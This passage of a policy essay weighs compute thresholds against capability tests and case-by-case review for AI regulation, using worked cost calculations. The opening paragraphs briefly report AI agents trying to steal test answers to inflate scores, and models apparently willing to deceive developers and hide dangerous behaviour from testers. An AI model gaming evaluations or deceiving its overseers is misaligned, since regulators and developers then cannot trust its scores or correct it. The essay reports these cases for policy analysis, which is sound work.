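Nobody knows the real error rates for tests of dangerous capabilities, because measuring them would require knowing independently which models are dangerous. The Hugging Face incident shows one way a score can mislead. OpenAI's agents tried to steal the test answers, which would have raised their score without showing that they could do the tasks. The break-in also showed hacking ability that the score would not have recorded.

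Results also depend on how testers run the model. A model like o1 may fail a task when given one minute and succeed when given an hour. Tools and additional software can make a similar difference. A model that fails a test may therefore still succeed for a criminal who gives it more time or better tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan also cite early experiments in which models seemed willing to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed. Researchers disagree about whether models would behave this way outside a laboratory. If they did, they might also hide dangerous behaviour from testers.

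Martino Lena points out that AI companies themselves decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. The article argues for a public classification of such choices and does not measure how much they matter, but a simple calculation shows that they could matter a great deal. Suppose a model gives usable weapons advice in one of every 1,000 attempts, on average. A company that stops after 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no such advice:

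0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

If a company made 10,000 attempts, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 1 in 20,000. Two honest companies could therefore test identical models and report opposite results.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if test results determined whether a law applied, developers might avoid investigating or disclosing dangerous properties so that it wouldn't cover them. This would be especially harmful now, because the public relies on the large developers for much of what it knows about their models. A compute threshold creates less of this problem, because developers have to plan their compute anyway.

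Regulators could run their own tests, but they are still developing the methods. Between September 2024 and June 2025, outside experts prepared six studies for the European Commission (2025) on how to categorise models and decide when they might pose systemic risks. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the Commission's AI Office held on the qualifications and independence that outside testers need. Testing is hardest during training, when a model's abilities are still changing, so a regulator that waits for firm results can't easily control how the developer trains or protects the model in the meantime.

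Even with these problems, a hacking test may reveal more about a model's ability to hack than a count of its training operations does, so the problems don't make compute the better measure of danger.

### A benchmark score is still a rule

A capability test can be applied without discretion. Suppose a law covers every model that answers at least 70% of the questions correctly on a named virology test, and fixes the version of the test and the tools and number of attempts allowed. This is a rule, because applying it requires only running the test and reading the score. It replaces compute with another proxy, performance on one set of virology questions.

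| Test for coverage | Rule or standard? | What it measures | When the developer knows its status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above a fixed number | Rule | Operations used in training | Usually before training |
| Fixed score on a named benchmark | Rule | Performance on that benchmark | After training, though it can forecast the score |
| SB 1047's equivalence clause, May 2024 | Mostly a standard | Expected performance compared with 2024 models | It has to predict before training, and a court may later disagree |
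| Designation under Annex XIII | Standard | Capabilities and impact, judged on seven criteria | When the Commission decides |

A fixed score protects developers from biased officials, but like any other rule it can be over- and under-inclusive. The virology test would cover a model that can answer textbook questions but can't help anyone in a laboratory, and would miss one that is dangerous only because it can hack. A test score is also easier to game than compute, and a model could score too high because the questions and answers were in its training data. If the regulator kept the questions secret to prevent this, developers would find it harder to forecast their models' scores.

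Officials could reduce these problems by replacing the test regularly, as an agency might update a compute threshold. If they could also ignore the score whenever it seemed misleading, the law would become more like a standard again.

### Regulating large developers instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced, broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Its duties could then extend to matters that no single model's compute reflects, such as how a company guards its algorithms or uses many small models together. The proposal still relies on a fixed number, and someone must decide which spending counts towards it. The sample wording includes work aimed at "reasoning capabilities comparable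 to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which is a standard. A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries, though Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts can already treat related companies as one. They expect the definition to need updating less often than a compute threshold, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models. But the law would miss a dangerous model from a developer that spent $200 million, and they admit they have no very good answer for serious risks from models behind the frontier.

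## When should the number settle a model's status, and when should it only prompt a judgement?

Within one law, a compute threshold can determine by itself whether some duties apply, and only select models for case-by-case review before others apply. The difficulty is deciding which duties should require that review.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's general principle is that cruder proxies should trigger lighter and less final duties. They would use compute mainly to identify which models need regulators' attention and to make companies spend enough on understanding those models. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks.

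They also let training compute trigger some precautions, such as protecting a model from theft before anyone knows what it can do. But they want developers to be able to drop these precautions if tests show the model doesn't need them. They would have liked Executive Order 14110 to give companies this option, and want the EU's codes of practice to vary the required safety measures according to test results.

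Regulators in other fields already use numbers this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the risk further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users to assess the systemic risks they pose.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) apply the same reasoning to a company's biggest decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. They argue that compute should not determine when a risky activity may go ahead. They prefer a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safety measures or pause.

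In theory, Koessler and colleagues would like to limit the probability and severity of harm directly. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate the risks of AI that reliably, so they would use such limits mainly to help choose the capability thresholds.

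Transformer recommends testing every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities and restricting only those whose results justify it. If models at one level of compute show no dangerous capabilities, lawmakers can raise the threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing a law's aim with what people can measure. Lawmakers could base a threshold on the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to make the model (such as training compute), the model itself (such as its test results) or the model's impact (such as its number of users). They advise lawmakers to start with the measure closest to the law's aim, then ask how early it becomes available, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

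Training-compute thresholds are practical to apply but poorly suited to most regulatory aims. Bommasani and colleagues therefore say that compute should not be used alone, and that it may work best as an easy initial filter, if lawmakers use it at all. Some people who commented on their draft called compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to reject them more firmly.

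### Letting the number decide

People who defend thresholds that settle a model's status usually value a clear scope. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends a fixed number with fairly light duties attached, praising SB 53 for its clear, narrow definition and for requiring disclosure instead of approval before release. But it warns that the number will go out of date, and that quarterly risk summaries, which companies must file even when nothing has changed, could become a formality.

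*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a much heavier compute-based duty, under which only developers that submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier models. The paper presents the freedom of developers below the threshold as a key advantage. It also predicts a small burden on industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year. The burden may be larger if Epoch AI is right that over 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030.

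*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as the main trigger even for a pause in AI development. It argues that tests can't fill this role because they may miss unknown risks, but that regulators can use them to adjust the compute threshold for everyone over time. Heim and Koessler would instead use test results to decide what the developer of a particular model must do.

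*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify compute limits. One would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. Three of the four would also require licensing or monitoring above a hundredth of their ban limit. Two of these proposals would ban the 400-billion-parameter model planned for 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the other two would require a licence or monitoring for it.

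Much of this disagreement is about timing. Regulators can't apply a capability threshold until there is a model to test, but a ban on training has to take effect before then. They can wait for the tests if the main danger comes from releasing a model, but not if the model might escape or someone might steal it during training. A treaty is another reason to use compute, because governments that distrust each other would probably agree more easily on a count of operations than on what a test result means.

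The two sides are much closer on light duties. Heim and Koessler accept a fixed number for notification. Schuett and colleagues, who want lawmakers to begin mostly with principles, say exact rules are already possible for the kinds of information developers must report. Heim and Koessler also accept heavier duties based on compute if the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. Their example is a duty on large providers of computing power to check their customers' identities.

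The right division may also change as people learn more. Schuett and colleagues would write specific rules only where the risks are well understood and it is clear what behaviour would reduce them, so they expect AI law to become more rule-based as knowledge improves. US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. Regulators began with detailed rules, which burdened power plants but did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and they moved towards principles from the 1990s. Better knowledge can therefore show that existing rules aim at the wrong things, as well as making new rules possible. Schuett and colleagues also point out that nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry, while AI regulators have less.

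### Five questions about each duty

These arguments suggest five questions that lawmakers could ask about each duty in a law:

| Question | Let the number settle the duty if | Require a review first if |
|---|---|---|
| How heavy is the duty? | Complying costs little | Complying costs a lot |
| How costly is each kind of mistake? | Wrongly exempting a model could be disastrous | Wrongly burdening a model is the larger loss |
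| Must the developer's status be known before training? | Yes, so there is no model to test | No, so test results can inform the decision |
| What does a review cost? | More than it would save | Less than it would save |
| Can a mistake be undone? | The developer can stop complying later at little loss | A wrongly imposed duty does permanent damage |

A duty's cost and its timing can favour different approaches. Suppose strong protection against theft costs $20 million per model. That expense is a reason to review the model before imposing the duty, but the protection has to start before anyone can test the model. A company can later relax security that proves unnecessary, though it won't recover the money already spent, but nobody can recall a stolen copy. The compute threshold should therefore decide whether the duty applies at first, and a review after training should decide whether it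 continues.

When a release is delayed, by contrast, the model already exists and testers can examine it. A wrong decision to delay is also hard to undo, since a developer can't recover the months in which its competitors were selling their models. Both points favour a review before the delay begins, or at least very early in it.

### Is a review worth its cost above the threshold?

An example with invented figures shows how much the weight of the duty matters. Suppose a threshold wrongly catches 30% of the models above it. A review costs $2 million per model and corrects half of these mistakes, so it frees 15% of all the models it examines from a duty they should not have had. The average saving is 15% of the cost of the duty:

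| Duty | Cost per model | Average saving from a review | Net result after paying for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | $50,000 | $7,500 | Loss of about $2 million |
| Testing and publication | $5 million | $750,000 | Loss of $1.25 million |
| Delayed release | $200 million | $30 million | Gain of $28 million |

Only the delayed release justifies a review. The general formula is:

break-even cost of the duty = cost of a review ÷ (share wrongly caught × share of those mistakes corrected)

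With these figures, it gives 2 ÷ (0.3 × 0.5), or about $13.3 million. Changing one assumption at a time moves the result:

| Assumption changed | Break-even cost of the duty |
|---|---|
| None | $13.3 million |
| The threshold wrongly catches 10% of models | $40 million |
| The threshold wrongly catches 50% of models | $8 million |
| The review corrects every mistake | $6.7 million |
| A review costs $500,000 | $3.3 million |
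| A review costs $10 million | $66.7 million |

The results for the lightest and heaviest duties hold throughout. Even if the threshold caught every model wrongly and reviews were perfect, a review could save only $50,000 on notification. A delay costing $200 million is far above every figure in the table. Testing and publication, at $5 million, would justify a review only if the review cost $500,000. Lawmakers therefore need good evidence mainly for duties between these extremes, but nobody knows what share of models the existing thresholds catch wrongly.

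Recurring duties, such as the annual audits in Illinois, can cost enough over several years to justify a review even when one year's cost would not. If an audit costs $3 million and a company has one model above the threshold, one year's audit is well below the break-even cost of $13.3 million, but five years of audits cost $15 million. A review that settles the company's status for all five years would just pay for itself.

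*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, argues that the choice of threshold makes little difference to how audits should work, but that any threshold must be open to change.

A slow review saves less money. If a delay would have lasted six months and the regulator takes three months to decide, an exempted developer avoids only half the delay. The average saving falls from $30 million to $15 million, which is still well above the $2 million cost.

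Reviews can also exempt dangerous models, especially since tests of dangerous capabilities are unreliable. Suppose a review wrongly exempts 5% of the models that the threshold rightly caught. Those models are 70% of the total, so 3.5% of all reviewed models would escape a delay they needed. The $28 million gain would disappear if the delay would have prevented more than $800 million of expected harm for each of them:

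28 ÷ 0.035 = 800

An 8% chance of a $10 billion disaster is an expected harm of $800 million. If dangerous models typically pose a risk that large, and the delay would remove it, lawmakers should keep the delay for every model above the threshold until they have a more reliable review.

The calculation also assumes that the delay is worth imposing. If the delay costs $200 million per model and 30% of the models don't need it, it has to prevent an average of at least $286 million of harm for each of the other models to justify its cost. A review can reduce the waste from a badly chosen duty, but it may not make the duty worthwhile.

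### When is it worth looking below the threshold?

Below the threshold, a review is meant to find dangerous models that the law would otherwise miss. Suppose 1% of these models are dangerous, and each dangerous one has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm from a model picked at random is:

0.01 × 0.01 × $1 billion = $100,000

A review of that model is worth at most $100,000, and it is worth that much only if reviewers always recognise the danger and can then remove it completely. At $2 million, the review would cost 20 times as much as it could save.

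Now suppose a warning sign raises the chance that a particular model is dangerous from 1% to 40%. The expected harm rises to $4 million, so a review is worth up to twice its cost. The review breaks even at a 20% chance of danger if it prevents all the harm, but at 40% if it prevents only half.

Few warning signs are that strong. The test in the earlier example identifies 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 models below the threshold, 10 are dangerous. The test flags eight of these and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about 7.5% of the flagged models are dangerous. Reviewing a flagged model is therefore worth at most about $750,000.

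Suppose regulators then give the 107 flagged models a second test that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first test's. On average, it would flag 6.4 of the eight dangerous models and 9.9 of the 99 harmless ones. About 39% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous, enough to justify a $2 million review if the review prevents most of the harm. Two tests that measure similar skills would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the second would add less information.

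Incident reports could be better evidence because they record what a model has done. An alert from the EU's scientific panel might also be strong evidence if its members had good information. Training mainly on biological data is easy to identify, but many harmless research models are trained that way, so it would justify a brief first check more readily than a full review.

Discretion over models below the threshold needs a trigger other than compute. A model just below the threshold is probably more dangerous than a tiny one, but reviewing every model in that range would amount to adding a lower compute threshold. It would not distinguish a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations from a harmless one trained with the same amount.

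This conclusion depends on the size of the possible harm. If each dangerous model had a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm instead of $1 billion, reviewing a random model would be worth up to $2 million and could just pay for itself. At $100 billion, it would be worth up to $10 million. Anyone who believes the higher figure should also accept that 2,000 models below the threshold would be expected to cause 0.2 disasters of that size. Someone who finds that believable has a reason to review every model below the threshold, though reviewing 2,000 of them would cost $4 billion and require far more experts than any regulator has.

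### Ways of combining the number with judgement

Lawmakers can combine a compute threshold with judgement in three main ways. One is a safe harbour, which exempts anyone who meets a stated condition from certain duties.

| Form | What a developer knows before training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The number settles light duties and prompts a review for heavy ones | Its light duties, and whether it will face a review | Its heavy duties stay uncertain until the review |
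| Presumption above the threshold | All the duties apply unless it wins an exemption | If the duties are heavy, developers of dangerous models will seek exemptions too |
| Safe harbour below the threshold | It is exempt from the listed duties | Dangerous small models escape unless the law makes an exception |

The first calculation implies that the compute threshold alone should trigger light duties, while heavy duties should require a review. The light duties can also make reviews cheaper. If every developer above the threshold already has to test its model and report the results, a review might cost the regulator only $500,000 instead of $2 million, and reviews would become worthwhile for duties costing more than $3.3 million.

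*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, with a similar structure. Developers of models trained with less compute would have to register them and run benchmarks. Developers of models trained with more would have to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment. Officials would decide whether to grant the permit, so the amount of compute would settle only whether a developer needed one.

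Before training, officials can examine only the developer's security, its safety plan and its results with smaller models. They have to rely on forecasts of the model's own dangerous abilities. A second decision before release would let them use the model's test results as well.

The EU presumes that a model above the threshold is covered, which saves money because the regulator reviews a model only if its developer asks. Suppose a threshold catches 100 models, 30 of them wrongly. Reviewing all 100 would cost $200 million. If only the developers of those 30 and of ten others ask for exemptions, the reviews cost $80 million. Either way, the reviews free 15 of the wrongly caught models, so they pay for themselves once the duties cost about $5.3 million per model, rather than $13.3 million.

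The saving depends on other developers not asking for relief. If a request costs the developer $1 million, asking for relief from a $5 million duty is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 20%. For a delay that would cost $200 million, a chance of just over 0.5% is enough. Almost every developer would then ask, including those with dangerous models, and the regulator would have to review nearly every model. Those reviews are worthwhile for such a costly duty, but they require enough qualified staff.

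A presumption suits precautions such as protection against theft, because the developer has to begin them before training but can stop them if it wins an exemption. It works less well for a required delay, because a developer waiting for a decision on its exemption is already being delayed.

On the figures above, exempting a random model below the threshold from review adds at most $100,000 of expected harm and saves $2 million. But a safe harbour with no exceptions would also protect a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous, for which a review is worth up to $4 million. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting small models from routine duties while letting the regulator act on specified warning signs. They could also promise that new duties would apply only from the date of the regulator's decision, with no penalty for having trained the model without them.

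California's definition in effect exempts every model below its threshold from SB 53's frontier-model duties, while the EU doesn't guarantee exemption for general-purpose models below its own threshold. A law could take a middle course by guaranteeing exemption below 10^23 operations and requiring a warning sign before regulators could review a model between 10^23 and 10^25, such as the DNA model Evo 2. Most hobbyists and many university researchers would be fully exempt.

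British nuclear regulators use a similar structure, though they measure risk directly. Koessler and colleagues report that a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In many industries, companies must reduce risks that fall between two such limits as far as is reasonably practicable. Fixed numbers therefore settle only the extreme cases, and the rest are left to judgement. A compute threshold would be less reliable for the top category, because a model far above it can still be harmless.

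### Do exceptions bring back uncertainty and lobbying?

Every exception takes away some of the certainty that makes a number attractive. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that companies unsure of a law's scope may do more than it requires, or break it by accident and face punishment. This uncertainty also harms the public through more litigation, higher enforcement costs and weaker protection from risk.

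Exceptions also give companies a reason to lobby. A company facing a delay that would cost it $200 million could rationally spend millions on lawyers and former officials to avoid it. A start-up with a similar model may not have the money to do the same. Officials who deal with the same few companies every year may come to depend on them for information.

*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI's comments on the draft California report, discusses similar worries about letting agencies update legal definitions. An agency might extend its powers far beyond what legislators intended, or lack the staff and knowledge to update the definitions well. The institute replies that predictable reviews, required procedures and consistent timelines can address these concerns.

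The same methods could constrain decisions about individual models. A law could list the evidence that counts towards an exemption, set a deadline for the decision and require the regulator to publish its reasons. Published decisions would also help later developers. If the regulator exempts one model because it can only transcribe speech, the developer of a similar model can expect the same result, and the regulator can eventually turn the exemption into a rule.

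Limiting who a judgement can affect also reduces uncertainty. In the earlier example, a clear threshold saved 2,000 small developers $10,000 each in legal advice, or $20 million in total. Much of that saving would disappear if regulators could review any of their models for any reason. If a safe harbour with a short list of warning signs left only 50 developers in doubt, those 50 would spend $500,000 on advice and the other 1,950 would still save $19.5 million.

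Fixed numbers attract lobbying too, as SB 53's revenue threshold and the 2002 limit on computer exports showed. But legislators change a number for everyone, usually in public, while an exemption can benefit one company and attract little attention. Procedures can reduce this problem but not remove it, so there is good reason to allow no exceptions from duties that cost less to meet than to dispute.

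Developers should not be able to grant themselves exemptions. Bommasani and colleagues use an earlier AI policy in New York to warn that a law may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them, because many will conclude that it doesn't. A regulator should have to approve each exemption, and the law has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If the exemption then takes effect automatically, an understaffed agency could accidentally allow dangerous models to be released, but if the duty continues, the agency has little reason to hurry. Where the duty is to delay a model's release, lawmakers could let the developer go ahead after the deadline only if independent testers had found no dangerous abilities.
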